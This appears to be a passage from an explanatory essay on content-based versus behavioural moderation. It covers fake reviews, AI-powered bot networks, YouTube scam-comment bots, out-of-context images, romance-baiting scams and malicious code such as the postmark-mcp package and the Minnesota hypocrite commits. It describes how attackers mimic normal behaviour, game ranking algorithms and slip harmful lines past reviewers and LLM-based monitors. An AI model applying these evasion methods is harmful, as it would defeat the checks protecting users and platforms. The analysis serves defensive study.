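The poor result for words was surprising because earlier researchers had detected fake reviews from their wording with about 90% accuracy. But they had paid online workers a dollar each to invent praise for hotels. Mukherjee and colleagues got 88.8% on those same reviews, so their classifier was not at fault. The paid workers' wording differed noticeably from that of honest reviewers, scoring 0.274 on one standard measure of difference. On Yelp the difference between fake and honest reviews was less than half as large, at 0.118 for hotels and 0.096 for restaurants.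 People who fake reviews for a living may be better at sounding like customers. *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020) also notes that classifiers do worse on fake reviews posted on real sites than on ones written for research.

However, the gap between 67.8% and 86% probably exaggerates the advantage of behaviour, because the decisions of Yelp's secret filter were treated as the correct answers. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that Yelp might be using behavioural clues. If so, a behavioural classifier would agree with Yelp even where Yelp was wrong, and a classifier that recognised a fake from its wording would be scored as wrong whenever Yelp had missed that fake.

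A network of over a thousand fake Twitter accounts provides evidence that doesn't depend on Yelp. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* summarises a 2023 study of the network by Yang and Menczer. The accounts posted ChatGPT-written text with stolen images, replied to each other and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. Their coordination revealed them, while the best available detectors of AI-written text could not tell them from human accounts. This is only one network, and text detectors have changed since, but the accounts combined recycled images with fluent text, which content monitors handle badly.

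### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can also use both kinds of evidence. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, PLOS ONE, 25 November 2026) uses a detector to estimate whether individual messages are AI-written, then adds up the results across users, periods and topics to find small campaigns that no single message would reveal.

For the test, Grimme had GPT write messages and planted them in real streams of posts. RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, was the best of several detectors. Its combined results showed clear patterns of the planted campaigns.

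A simple calculation shows why it helps to add up flags across many messages. Suppose a detector flags 70% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. A flag on one message then proves little. But among 1,100 human messages on a topic in an hour, the detector should flag about 110, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20. If 100 of the 1,100 are AI-written, it should flag about 170. The operator can then be fairly sure that something unusual is happening, without knowing which messages are responsible. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) had also concluded in *Lost in Transformation* that unreliable classifiers can reveal a campaign if it spreads enough artificial content at the same time.

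When Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it showed growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The test with planted campaigns is stronger evidence, because Grimme knew the right answer.

This method can miss recycled content, because a detector of AI-written text should not flag a human's post that someone has copied word for word. Adding up the detector's results won't help, so the operator has to count something else, such as repeated links. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) describes a network on X, formerly Twitter, that its researchers found this way. Between May and July 2024, the network's accounts posted more and more links to suspicious websites, some of which imitated or duplicated other sites.

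Several cases from 2026 involved posts that reveal little when viewed individually. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Kommentare täuschten Zustimmung vor*, reported the removal of more than a thousand Instagram accounts belonging to a commercial network that used automated comments to simulate approval. A friendly comment contains little that a content monitor would reject. Bell (2026), in *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam*, traced fake promotions in the name of a famous YouTuber to one large cryptocurrency scam network.

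In *Manufactured debate*, Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments that people and bots left on European broadcasters' Facebook and Instagram accounts in the year to March 2026. They found political campaigns, hate speech by bots and commercial spam, with more coordinated activity about Iran than about any other topic. Platforms are also automating their response, and in July Chen (2026) reported in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* that Reddit was turning to AI.

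### What imitation costs

Behaviour can be imitated too. Researchers encountered this problem early in intrusion detection, where a program looks for break-ins by comparing a computer's activity with its normal activity. An intruder who knows what is normal can make harmful activity resemble it, which researchers call *mimicry*.

Imitating behaviour usually takes more work than copying text. A thousand accounts can post the same good text with almost no extra effort, but each account needs its own history of behaviour.

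Suppose a platform recommends posts only from accounts with 30 days of ordinary activity. An operator can let all the accounts age at once, so preparing a thousand takes no longer than preparing one. But if looking ordinary takes ten minutes a day per account, a thousand accounts require 5,000 hours of work. Requiring real activity therefore adds work for every account, whereas a waiting period alone does little to stop a patient operator.

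Imitating normal behaviour can also defeat the purpose of the campaign. A customer who orders 10,000 followers by Friday is paying for many accounts to do the same thing in a short time. An operator who spreads the follows over six months to make them look natural has not delivered the order.

Cao and colleagues tried to prove that SynchroTrap limits an attacker who spreads actions out. They divided the detection period into *w* windows and showed that the number of accounts that could act on one target without detection is less than the number of ways to choose half of the windows, even if the attacker has unlimited accounts. But with one-hour windows and a week of data, *w* is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to protect anyone. The real limit is lower because the proof does not account for how strict the similarity threshold is, but Cao and colleagues could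 not calculate it. In practice, the extra expense and lost revenue restrain attackers.

Labour is part of that expense. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compares campaigns on several continents in which paid or directed accounts posed as ordinary citizens, and finds that their patterns were remarkably similar. Its explanation, drawn from the economics of employment, is that the people running these accounts, unlike members of a real movement, don't care about the cause, so many put little effort into giving each account a distinct personality or varying what it does. Supervising them more closely would cost money that campaigns seldom have.

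AI agents may weaken this explanation. An operator can have them produce a different persona and timetable for every account, which would eliminate most of the 5,000 hours in the example. ChatGPT wrote the posts in the 2023 Twitter network, and coordination still exposed the network, but agents have become much more capable since then.

Imitating ordinary behaviour is easiest when the adversary needs only one success. A student who hands in a single copied essay has an ordinary record because the rest of their behaviour is ordinary. Someone who wants to insert one harmful line into a software project can first spend years becoming a trusted contributor. Neither needs a network, so there is no coordination to detect.

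### Hijacked and purchased accounts

An adversary can also take over an account that already has a history instead of building one. Facebook's security team examined how attackers had obtained some of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught promoting rogue apps. Only 28.6% were fake, while attackers had taken over 42.9% with malware and 21.4% by tricking the owners. These percentages are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the team may have classified very few accounts, but theft was evidently common.

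A monitor that trusts old or well-connected accounts will trust many accounts that attackers control. Cao and colleagues compared SynchroTrap's results with those of SybilRank, a system that looks for fake accounts with few links to real users. SybilRank gave low ranks to many of the accounts SynchroTrap flagged, but it ranked others in the middle or near the top. Attackers uploading spam photographs seemed to prefer well-connected accounts, which reach more people.

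SynchroTrap could catch these accounts because it examined their activity that week and ignored their history. It can also catch accounts bought from a dealer, as long as the buyer uses many of them together, but it will miss a single hijacked account used alone. Other detectors look for sudden changes from an account's own earlier behaviour, though honest people also change their habits.

Because some accounts are hijacked, the monitor may also punish victims. Facebook responded to large groups of flagged accounts with challenges such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be hard for automated programs. It also cancelled only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the group, so the owner's own likes and photographs had a good chance of surviving. As a result of this leniency, 5% to 15% of the flagged accounts were caught a second time, after either the owner or the attacker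 had passed the challenge.

### People without a history

New users have no record, whether or not they are honest. MarTech's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* describes research by Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas, who found that Yelp's filter was more likely to hide reviews from new accounts. Some of those reviews must come from real customers writing for the first time. The 86% that behavioural classifiers scored on Yelp's reviews may partly reflect this pattern, since a classifier could raise its score by flagging new accounts as Yelp's filter does.

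An operator can limit what new accounts can do instead of rejecting their work, for example by showing their posts to fewer people at first. This delays honest newcomers somewhat and makes throwaway accounts less useful. Content can also partly make up for missing information about users. *Credible Review Detection with Limited Information using Consistency Features* (Mukherjee, Dutta and Weikum, 2017) notes that many sites lack the rich user information that earlier detectors needed, and proposes judging reviews by their consistency instead.

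### Crowds that organise themselves

Real movements also coordinate. If a trade union asks its members to post the same message at noon, hundreds of accounts will post it within an hour, and a program that looks only at timing may mistake them for a bot network. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, describe telling an orchestrated operation from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd as a persistent challenge.

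People can be too quick to suspect covert manipulation. For example, claims went viral that strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex had silenced Russian bots, but Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

Requiring repeated matches helps. The union members would match at noon, but they would follow different people and like different pages the rest of the week, so their similarity over the week would be low. Accounts used only for the campaign would have a much higher similarity. More fundamentally, the offence under Meta's policy is deception about identity, as when one person poses as five hundred, and five hundred people who post the same message under their own names are not doing that. SynchroTrap measures only coordination, so somebody still has to find out whether the identities are false.

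### Privacy and secrecy

A content monitor needs only the item it is checking, whereas SynchroTrap, to find two million malicious accounts, had to process everyone else's activity too, which came to terabytes a day. It could also trace a suspicious group back to its IP addresses, browser types and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser.

SynchroTrap didn't need anyone's real name or the text of their messages, and an operator could delete the activity records after each weekly comparison. But a log of what each account did, when and from where is sensitive even without names. François notes that anonymity lets vulnerable people take part in public debate and argues that banning it would do little to stop well-funded deceivers.

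Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Facebook kept SynchroTrap's thresholds confidential, and publishing them would presumably have helped attackers stay just below them. A user wrongly flagged by SynchroTrap therefore had much less information for contesting the decision than a sender who could see the fifteen words Graham's filter had used. François wanted platforms to explain how they notify the people affected, including those who had acted in good faith, and whether those people can appeal.

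## Does the harm have to appear in the text under review?

Facebook had to process terabytes of activity from all its users each day to find malicious accounts by their behaviour. That would be unnecessary if posts always contained enough evidence. Graham argued that spam does contain enough, because a spammer has to deliver a message and a filter can read it. Supporters of the other three views reply that a content monitor may never receive the message, because the text it reads may be copied word for word from an honest person while the scam is somewhere else.

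### The argument from identical text

The argument assumes that a content monitor bases its decision on the item alone and that a complete copy is the same item as the original, so the monitor must treat both alike. Suppose a viewer writes under a cooking video, "I made this for my dad and he asked for seconds", and an hour later a bot posts the same sentence. Even a more capable language model could not distinguish the two comments from their text.

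A critic can reject the first premise, because the operator could give the monitor more input. They can also reply that a monitor meant to keep out insults and scams should accept the bot's sentence.

### What reading the text adds

Bayes' theorem shows how much a monitor can learn from a text:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(text | dishonest) / P(text | honest)

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone reads a submission, that it is dishonest, and the posterior odds are the odds after someone has read it. The fraction compares how often dishonest and honest people submit this particular text.

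Suppose one comment in 100 is a copy, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. If bots copy honest comments at random, every text is as common among the copies as among the honest comments. The fraction is then 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99, so the monitor cannot use the text to tell a copy from an honest comment.

Copiers usually prefer popular material, though. If a comment is five times as common among copies as among honest comments, the odds that it is a copy rise to 5 to 99, or about 5%. But a monitor that rejected all such comments would still reject about 20 honest ones for every copy.

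### The limit on any content-only test

A second formula limits what a monitor can achieve over many items. It uses the *total variation distance*, or TV, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

TV = ½ ∑ |P(text | dishonest) − P(text | honest)|

The sum covers every possible text. TV is 0 if honest and dishonest people submit the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. For any monitor that reads only the text:

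catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

Rejecting a text adds its share of the dishonest submissions to the monitor's catch rate and its share of the honest submissions to the false-alarm rate. The gap between the two rates is therefore largest when the monitor rejects exactly those texts that are more common among dishonest submissions than among honest ones, and this largest gap equals the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions.

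In the following example, the monitor can recognise only three grades of comment, and the copiers choose good originals.

| Grade | Share of honest comments | Share of copied comments |
|---|---|---|
| Dull | 20% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 40% |
| Excellent | 20% | 60% |

TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4), or 0.4. A quality filter that rejects dull comments catches no copies and rejects 20% of the honest comments, so it does worse than rejecting comments at random. To reach the limit, a filter would have to reject the excellent comments, which would catch 60% of the copies with a false-alarm rate of 20%, but no platform wants to delete its best comments. The text does contain some evidence of copying in this case, but the evidence is the comment's high quality, which the monitor is supposed to reward.

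Researchers have mostly used this limit to study a different problem, telling AI-written text from human writing. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the lowest possible average error as ½ × (1 − TV) when both kinds of text are equally common. In the example above, that would be 30%. Better algorithms can bring a detector's error closer to this limit but not below it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that a detector can reach such a limit exactly in some cases, so no stricter limit holds in general.

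Honest writers also differ from one another, which makes it harder to treat them all fairly. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) describes a university where one student's writing differs from AI output by a total variation distance of only 0.05. If the university caps the false-alarm rate at 1% for every student, no detector that reads a single essay can catch more than 6% of AI-written essays.

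According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), even a small difference between two sources becomes easy to detect with enough independent samples. If single items show no difference at all, more independent samples don't help. But a monitor that read an account's comments together might detect a copier by the mixture of styles, since an honest account's comments all come from one person.

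### Copied comments on YouTube

Na, Cho and Shin (2023), in *Evolving Bots*, studied accounts whose comments were harmless but whose profile pages advertised scams. In August 2022 they took a list of the top 1,000 YouTube creators in the United States and collected comments from each creator's 50 most recent videos. For each video, they gathered up to 1,000 comments, in YouTube's ranking order, and up to ten replies to each comment. The dataset contains 22.5 million comments by 12.5 million accounts on 45,322 videos.

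They found 1,134 bots working for 72 scam campaigns. Bots had commented on 14,380 of the videos, or 31.73%. The bots copied other viewers' comments or changed them slightly, so their remarks suited the video. YouTube discourages outside links in comments, and the bots put theirs on their channel pages. A viewer had to click the commenter's name and then the link to reach the scam.

Romance scams, which posed as dating or escort services to get personal and financial information, accounted for 34 of the campaigns and appeared on 28.8% of the videos. Another 29 campaigns offered fake vouchers for game currency and concentrated on videos about games, animation and humour, which attract the young viewers most likely to want a voucher. Half of the bots commented on fewer than seven videos each, but the most active commented on 479.

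The bots tended to copy popular comments. The comments they copied had an average of 707 likes, about 18 times as many as the average comment in the same section. These comments were almost two days old on average when the bots copied them, so viewers had had time to like them. The copies averaged only 27 likes, but YouTube still ranked the copy above the original in 21.2% of cases.

More than half of the bots had at least one comment among the first 20 under a video, the batch that YouTube loads by default. Na and colleagues concluded that the bots had exploited the ranking algorithm, but they couldn't test this directly because YouTube doesn't publish the algorithm. They also collected only highly ranked comments, so their sample probably overrepresents bots whose comments ranked well.

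In one campaign, 60 of the 63 bots also replied to each other's comments, which may have helped those comments rise. The bots' replies were slightly closer in meaning to the comments they answered than other users' replies were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.944 against 0.924. A monitor that scored replies for relevance would have scored the bots' replies slightly higher on average.

The researchers then checked the accounts every month from 30 October 2022 to 30 April 2023. At the end, 590 (52%) were still active. The surviving bots had an estimated exposure 1.28 times that of the banned ones. This estimate is rough because it assumes that viewers click on a commenter's profile, and then on the link, as readily as they interact with the creator's videos.

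### How clustering and a profile check found the bots

Na and colleagues could not inspect 12.5 million profiles, so they first looked for comments that resembled other comments. They trained a language model, YouTuBERT, on YouTube comments and used it to turn each comment into an embedding. They then used DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, to group comments whose embeddings were close together. They treated every comment in a group as suspicious, including the original, because similarity alone doesn't show which comment came first.

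To choose the filter's settings, three people labelled 24,706 comments as suspicious or harmless. With those settings, the filter caught 82% of the comments labelled suspicious (a recall of 0.82), and 64% of the comments it flagged had that label (a precision of 0.64). The false-alarm rate calculated from these figures is about 7.6%. It should be lower for comments in general, because all the comments in this test came from groups of similar comments.

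In the second step, the researchers visited the profiles of the suspicious accounts, about 308,000 or 2.46% of all commenters. A program collected links from five places on each channel page and discarded those to social networks and other very popular websites. It also dropped any domain that appeared only once, since that was probably somebody's personal site. The researchers looked up the remaining 74 domains in services that track online fraud, which confirmed 72 as scams. They counted an account as a bot only if its page contained one of those 72 domains.

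The filter would have been a terrible monitor by itself. It selected about 270 accounts for every confirmed bot, partly because it was designed to find comments that looked copied, not scams. Its 0.64 precision is therefore a poor guide to how many flagged accounts were running a scam, and the paper gives no precision or recall for the whole process. The filter was useful because it reduced the number of profiles to visit by a factor of 40, and links on the profiles then provided the evidence that was missing from the comments.

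Na and colleagues described their count as a lower bound because the filter missed some suspicious comments. They also warned that bots using large language models could write new comments from a video's captions instead of imitating a viewer. Clustering would then find fewer of them. A link on a bot's profile could still be found, but the operator would need another way to choose which profiles to check. Na and colleagues suggested starting with accounts that reach the first 20 comments, which alone would have covered more than half of the bots found.

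### What researchers have measured since

Cho (2024) extended the YouTube study in *Disguised interactions* and reported 2,114 bots on 30.49% of the videos collected. That is almost twice as many bots as in the first study, on about the same share of videos.

*Like, Comment, Get Scammed*, a separate study by Li, Rahmati and Nikiforakis presented in early 2024, examined scams whose payload was visible in the comment itself. The scammers posted phone numbers or Telegram names and urged viewers to get in touch about a prize or an investment. Over six months, the researchers collected 8.8 million comments from 20 YouTube channels and identified 206,306 scam comments from 10,541 accounts.

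They used three filters. One searched the text for contact details, suspicious words and unusual symbols that resemble ordinary letters. Another compared the commenter's profile picture with the channel owner's, and a third looked for scripted conversations in which replies followed each other within seconds. Of the scam comments found by at least one filter, the text filter found 94%. Its share of all scam comments could be lower, but the result suggests that reading the text works well when the payload is there. In a random sample of 300 flagged comments, only two were false alarms.

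About 60% of these scam comments disappeared during the study, most of them within a day. YouTube, the channel owner or the scammer could have deleted them. The accounts lasted much longer, with only 31% deactivated over the six months. At least 4,802 of the accounts also had contact details in their usernames, where a monitor that read only the body of a comment would miss them.

A creator's experience is consistent with this. Lon.TV (2025) switched YouTube's comment moderation from its default setting to "strict" and saw noticeably less cryptocurrency spam, but the change did little to reduce pornographic bots. This is one channel's unmeasured impression.

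### Genuine photographs with false captions

A photograph can also be harmless until someone adds a claim about it. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of these images, which researchers call *out-of-context*. An unedited photograph of an Amish parade in Ohio in 2020 was shared as evidence that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Another photograph, also unedited, showed the presidents of Ukraine and Singapore with a caption that called Ukraine's president the prime minister of New Zealand.

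These cases are common. For *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had 83 people classify the claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks, and examined the accompanying images in a large subset. In recent years, about 80% of the claims relied on an image, video or recording. Among misleading images, false context was more common than edited or AI-generated content, and more common than false text presented as an image. It still accounted for most misleading images when the study ended in November 2023, although AI-generated images had increased sharply that year.

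More recent figures suggest the pattern has continued. Jaidka and colleagues cite a study of 49 fact-checking organisations in which out-of-context material was the largest category of visual misinformation checked in 2026, ahead of manipulated images and AI-generated images, which were counted separately. But fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, so neither study measures how common out-of-context images are online. The studies also don't show how many people the images misled.

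An unedited picture has none of the irregularities that software can detect in some edited ones. A detector of AI-generated images will correctly classify the Amish photograph as real. *MIC* (2026) notes that most such detectors test whether an image is synthetic, not whether it fits the claim made about it.

In most of the false-context cases that Dufour and colleagues examined, the false claim was written on the image itself. A monitor that can read text in images would have the whole message, but it would still need to know the photograph's date and location. Fact-checkers often use a reverse image search to look for earlier copies online, and a copy with a different date or place can disprove the claim.

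Tests of automated detectors suggest that outside evidence helps. On a standard collection of matched and mismatched captions, CLIP, a model that compares images with text, was right 66.0% of the time. Two detectors that also search for evidence on the web scored 84.7% and 88.4%. Jaidka and colleagues report these results from earlier work. The results don't isolate the effect of the web search, because the detectors also differ in design, and a fourth system scored 77.1%.

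### Letting the monitor read more

Someone who agrees with Graham could accept all this and still defend content monitoring. A spammer has to deliver a message, but it may be on the profile page or in the caption. Both are content, so an operator can have the monitor check them too.

The mathematics supports this defence. Schnell points out that the limit applies to a particular observation, so changing the observation changes the limit. If a monitor reads both the comment and the profile, its best possible decision can't be worse than one based on the comment alone, because it could always ignore the profile.

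The improvement can be large. If bots copy comments at random, TV for the comments is 0. In the YouTube study, 57% of the bots had profile links from shortening services, which replace a web address with a shorter one that hides the destination. If we assume that 1% of honest commenters also have such a link, a monitor that rejected every account with one would have a catch rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Na and colleagues found that 644 of the 742 shortened links they examined led to scams, but they looked only at accounts that were already suspicious.

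Giving a monitor more material doesn't guarantee a better decision. When Shah and colleagues tested LLM judges with outdated standards, the judges did worse with an incomplete index than with none. A monitor that reads profiles also has to follow shortened links to see where they lead, and the owner of the linked page can change it after the check. Reading profiles also raises privacy concerns, which were one reason Na and colleagues limited the number they visited.

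For photographs, the wider reading overlaps with other views because the monitor needs more than the caption, which is content. It also needs either an earlier copy of the photograph, which requires attribution, or a reliable record of its date, which is provenance.

### Where the payload lies

How far this defence goes depends on where the payload is.

| Location | Examples | What the monitor needs |
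|---|---|---|
| In the item | A phone number in a scam comment; the advertisement in the Aylen Skye video | The item |
| Beside the item | A scam link on a YouTube bot's profile; the link in the Tiffany Sloane account's highlights; a false caption | The profile, linked page or caption, and sometimes outside facts |
| Only in its use | Friendly messages that prepare someone for a fraud; old videos on a channel that a scammer later buys | Later events or information about the people involved |

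The last row is the hardest for Graham's side, because the harmful message may not exist yet when the monitor makes its decision. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks or months before suggesting a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. One described copying and pasting from scripts. Low-level workers won the victim's trust, and senior staff took over to ask for money.

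The researchers tested three moderation tools on 250 artificial conversations that covered only the friendly stages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% of them, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8%, and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%. The researchers judged all of these flags to be mistakes. For example, OpenAI's tool classified an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment.

Llama Guard's failure is the most informative because it had flagged 97.6% of conversations about tax scams, in which the threats and demands were explicit. The other two tools mainly check for abusive language and had missed all the tax scams as well. All three examined one message at a time. Gressel and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole conversation instead, to detect when rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments. That could expose the fraud before the victim pays, but there would still be no good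 reason to reject the first friendly message.

A change of ownership can have a similar effect. Alejandro Cuevas, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Nicolas Christin identified thousands of YouTube channels that had changed their name, description and subject, typically after a sale (*Chameleon Channels*, 2025, described in Silverman, *How repurposed YouTube channels spread misinformation and undermine platform integrity*, 2025). The earlier videos may have been honest, and a monitor that accepted them when they appeared made no mistake. The buyer wants the audience those videos attracted. A monitor could detect the change of name and subject only by comparing the channel with its past.

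A copied essay also belongs in the last row, since its only harm is the student's false claim to have done the work. The monitor can read everything the student handed in, including the title page, but it will find only a good essay with the student's name on it.

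## Code review: a small harmful change inside genuine code

A program that steals passwords has to contain, or at least fetch, the code that steals them, whereas a copied essay can be entirely harmless. Graham's argument for reading the message should therefore work better for software than for YouTube comments. Reviewers still miss harmful lines, partly because what a line does can depend on distant parts of the program.

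### What reviewers examine

Reviewers see software as either a *patch* or a *package*. A patch lists the lines a programmer wants to add to or remove from an existing project. A package contains a whole program, or a component of one, for others to download and use.

Anyone can submit a patch to the Linux kernel. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Wu and Lu, describes how maintainers review these patches. At the time, the kernel had more than 28 million lines of code and over 22,000 contributors. A contributor emails a patch to the maintainers of the relevant part, who read it, sometimes run tools that look for common mistakes, and apply it if they consider it valid. A patch for the stable versions must fix one real bug, be obviously correct, and be no longer than 100 lines. These rules keep patches readable, but they encourage a busy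 reviewer to check mainly whether a patch does what the contributor says it does.

Public registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python) receive too many packages for people to read, so automated scanners often check them first. Static scanners check the code, without running it, for suspicious features such as deliberately unreadable code or connections to outside servers. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that many harmless packages have the same features, which leads to false alarms. Dynamic scanners run the package and record what it does. LLM judges can also review code.

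People have good reason to trust code that has worked for years, because its users have already found many of its faults. A clone inherits this advantage. It also passes the original's tests, because tests mostly check whether a program does what its users want and seldom whether it does anything else. A quality score for the whole package will be high too, just as innocent words improved a spam message's score in Graham's filter.

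### Repackaged Android apps

*Dissecting Android Malware* (Zhou and Jiang, 2012) analysed 1,260 malicious Android apps from 49 malware families, which had appeared between August 2010 and October 2011. Of these, 1,083 (86.0%) were legitimate apps that someone had taken apart, added a payload to and put back together. The originals included paid apps, popular games and a security tool that Google had released to remove earlier malware.

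The 86% figure makes repackaging look more widespread than it was, because two groups of related malware, DroidKungFu and AnserverBot, supplied just over half of the samples. Only 25 of the 49 malware families used it. The figure is also a share of malicious apps, so we can't tell from it how many copied apps had a payload.

Zhou and Jiang identified many of these apps by comparing them with the originals. If a sample had the same package name as a free app in the official Android Market, they downloaded the official version and manually examined the differences, which typically contained the payload. If they couldn't get the original, they disassembled the sample and judged whether the suspicious code was a natural part of the app's main function.

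In November 2011, the best of four antivirus products detected 79.6% of the samples and the worst detected only 20.2%. Checking component names would not have helped much, because the malware's makers often chose names that resembled official Google modules. Signatures could also mislead, because one family signed its apps with a private key that anyone could download with Android's open-source code, and some popular modified versions of Android trusted that key.

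Four families used what Zhou and Jiang call an update attack, in which the app installs its payload later while pretending to update itself. In some of these apps, the payload was on a remote server, so comparing the app with the original reveals the code that fetches the update but not what the update will do.

### Subtracting the original

Recycling code works against the attacker once a reviewer identifies the original, because the reviewer can then compare the two versions and has to judge only the differences.

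Suppose a registry receives a calendar program with 20,012 lines. A fingerprint search finds a well-known calendar program with 20,000 lines, and a line-by-line comparison shows that 19,995 are the same. The reviewer then has only 17 added lines and 5 removed lines to read. The removed lines matter because an attacker can do harm by deleting a security check, without adding anything suspicious.

Subtraction also reduces the false alarms that build up when a monitor scores a long item in segments. Suppose an automated reviewer examines code in blocks of ten lines and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest blocks. The whole program has about 2,000 blocks, so if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

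1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The difference fills only three blocks, two for the additions and one for the deletions, so the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%. Even if the operator made the reviewer so much more sensitive that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest blocks, it would stop only about 14% of honest programs with a difference of this size.

The reviewer's question also changes, from whether the program is a good calendar to why a calendar needs 17 new lines that send its owner's contacts to an unfamiliar address. A reviewer would rightly answer yes to the first question, but would probably reject the program if asked the second.

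Subtraction has three requirements:

- The reviewer has to find the right original. *Dirty-Waters* (2024), which describes a tool for detecting warning signs in software packages, notes that without a label for the exact release, nobody can trace a package version to its exact source. If the reviewer compares the package with an older version, years of honest changes appear in the difference and may hide the payload again.
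- The original has to be sound. According to *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), attackers put code for stealing cryptocurrency into 18 widely used npm packages in September 2025. If someone had cloned one of the infected versions, subtracting that version would have removed the payload from view.
- The difference has to be small enough to review. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) notes that forks, which are separately developed copies of a project, are common in open-source software, but that attackers can also use them to disguise harmful changes while keeping much of the original code. An honest fork may have thousands of new lines, so a large difference is not a sign of dishonesty.

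When no original is available, a reviewer can look for parts that don't belong together. Tian, Yao and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Code Heterogeneity for High-Precision Classification of Repackaged Malware* that repackaged malware is hard to classify partly because it behaves much like a harmless app. Their method therefore looks for differences in behaviour within a single app. The method resembles style-shift detection for essays and is likely to have the same difficulty with honest work by several people.

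### One line in postmark-mcp

A 2025 case resembles the calendar example. Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, had published code on GitHub for an MCP server, a program that lets an AI assistant use an outside service through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Someone else copied this code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly sent a blind copy of every email to the package developer's server.

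Koi, a security company that sells package monitoring, found the line after its software flagged a change in behaviour between versions. By Koi's account, nothing else had changed, so anyone who compared 1.0.16 with the previous version would have had only one line to read. The line was suspicious because it sent every user's mail to the same outside address. A blind copy might not look alarming by itself, since an email tool has to support them.

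Koi described the developer as a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub, so the developer's reputation gave no reason for suspicion. Postmark stated that it had never published its MCP server on npm, which means the package was an impersonation from its first version, when all its code was still harmless. Checking who was entitled to use the Postmark name would therefore have caught the package earlier than any code review could.

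Postmark and Koi both emphasised that the package had built trust over 15 clean versions, and Koi described tools that stay legitimate for months. This clean record may have lasted only two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. It also gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, which is about one week's worth by Koi's figure of 1,500 a week. Because a developer can publish fifteen versions in an afternoon, the number of versions is weak evidence that a package is trustworthy.

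Koi's estimate that the package affected about 300 organisations is a guess that assumes 20% of weekly downloads were in active use. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. From then on, a lookup could stop new installations. The developer had deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

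### The Minnesota patches

A patch already separates the changes from the existing code, so Linux kernel reviewers don't have to. Wu and Lu, who were researchers at the University of Minnesota, studied what can still go wrong. They used the term *hypocrite commit* for a small patch that fixes a minor problem but also introduces a serious one.

Such a patch can look correct because a vulnerability often needs several conditions, and existing code may already meet all but the one the patch adds. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines sees a plausible repair. Recognizing the harm requires knowing how distant parts of the program use the same data. In one earlier case, an apparently sensible repair to the kernel's memory handling created a vulnerability that lasted five years, although Wu and Lu had no reason to think its author meant harm.

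They estimated how often maintainers catch such mistakes from the kernel's history between January 2015 and August 2020. They looked at *use-after-free* bugs, in which a program continues to use a piece of memory after giving it up. The catch rate was

caught during review / (caught during review + accepted and discovered later)

The baseline catch rate was 56.6%. The rate was 19.4% for concurrency bugs, which involve several parts of a program running at the same time. Wu and Lu called these rates upper bounds because nobody can count accepted bugs that are still undiscovered. They assumed that contributors were acting in good faith, so the rates mainly measure how well reviewers catch honest mistakes. Someone introducing a bug deliberately could choose a kind that is harder to catch.

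Wu and Lu also ran an experiment on the maintainers, which provides much weaker evidence. In August 2020 they sent patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted their paper, later examined all five patches. One was unrelated to the experiment and had come from the wrong account by accident. Another turned out to be valid, and the maintainers accepted it. The other three contained bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because of the bugs.

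The committee concluded that the paper's account was misleading in some cases and that the experiments did not convincingly support its main claims. Three patches are also far too few to estimate a catch rate. The committee's reviewers had placed the paper in the top 5% of submissions. They had judged it from the text, as conference reviewers normally do, and nobody had checked the patches.

### The dispute over the experiment

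The maintainers hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security professionals and academics objected that the researchers had used open-source developers as human subjects.

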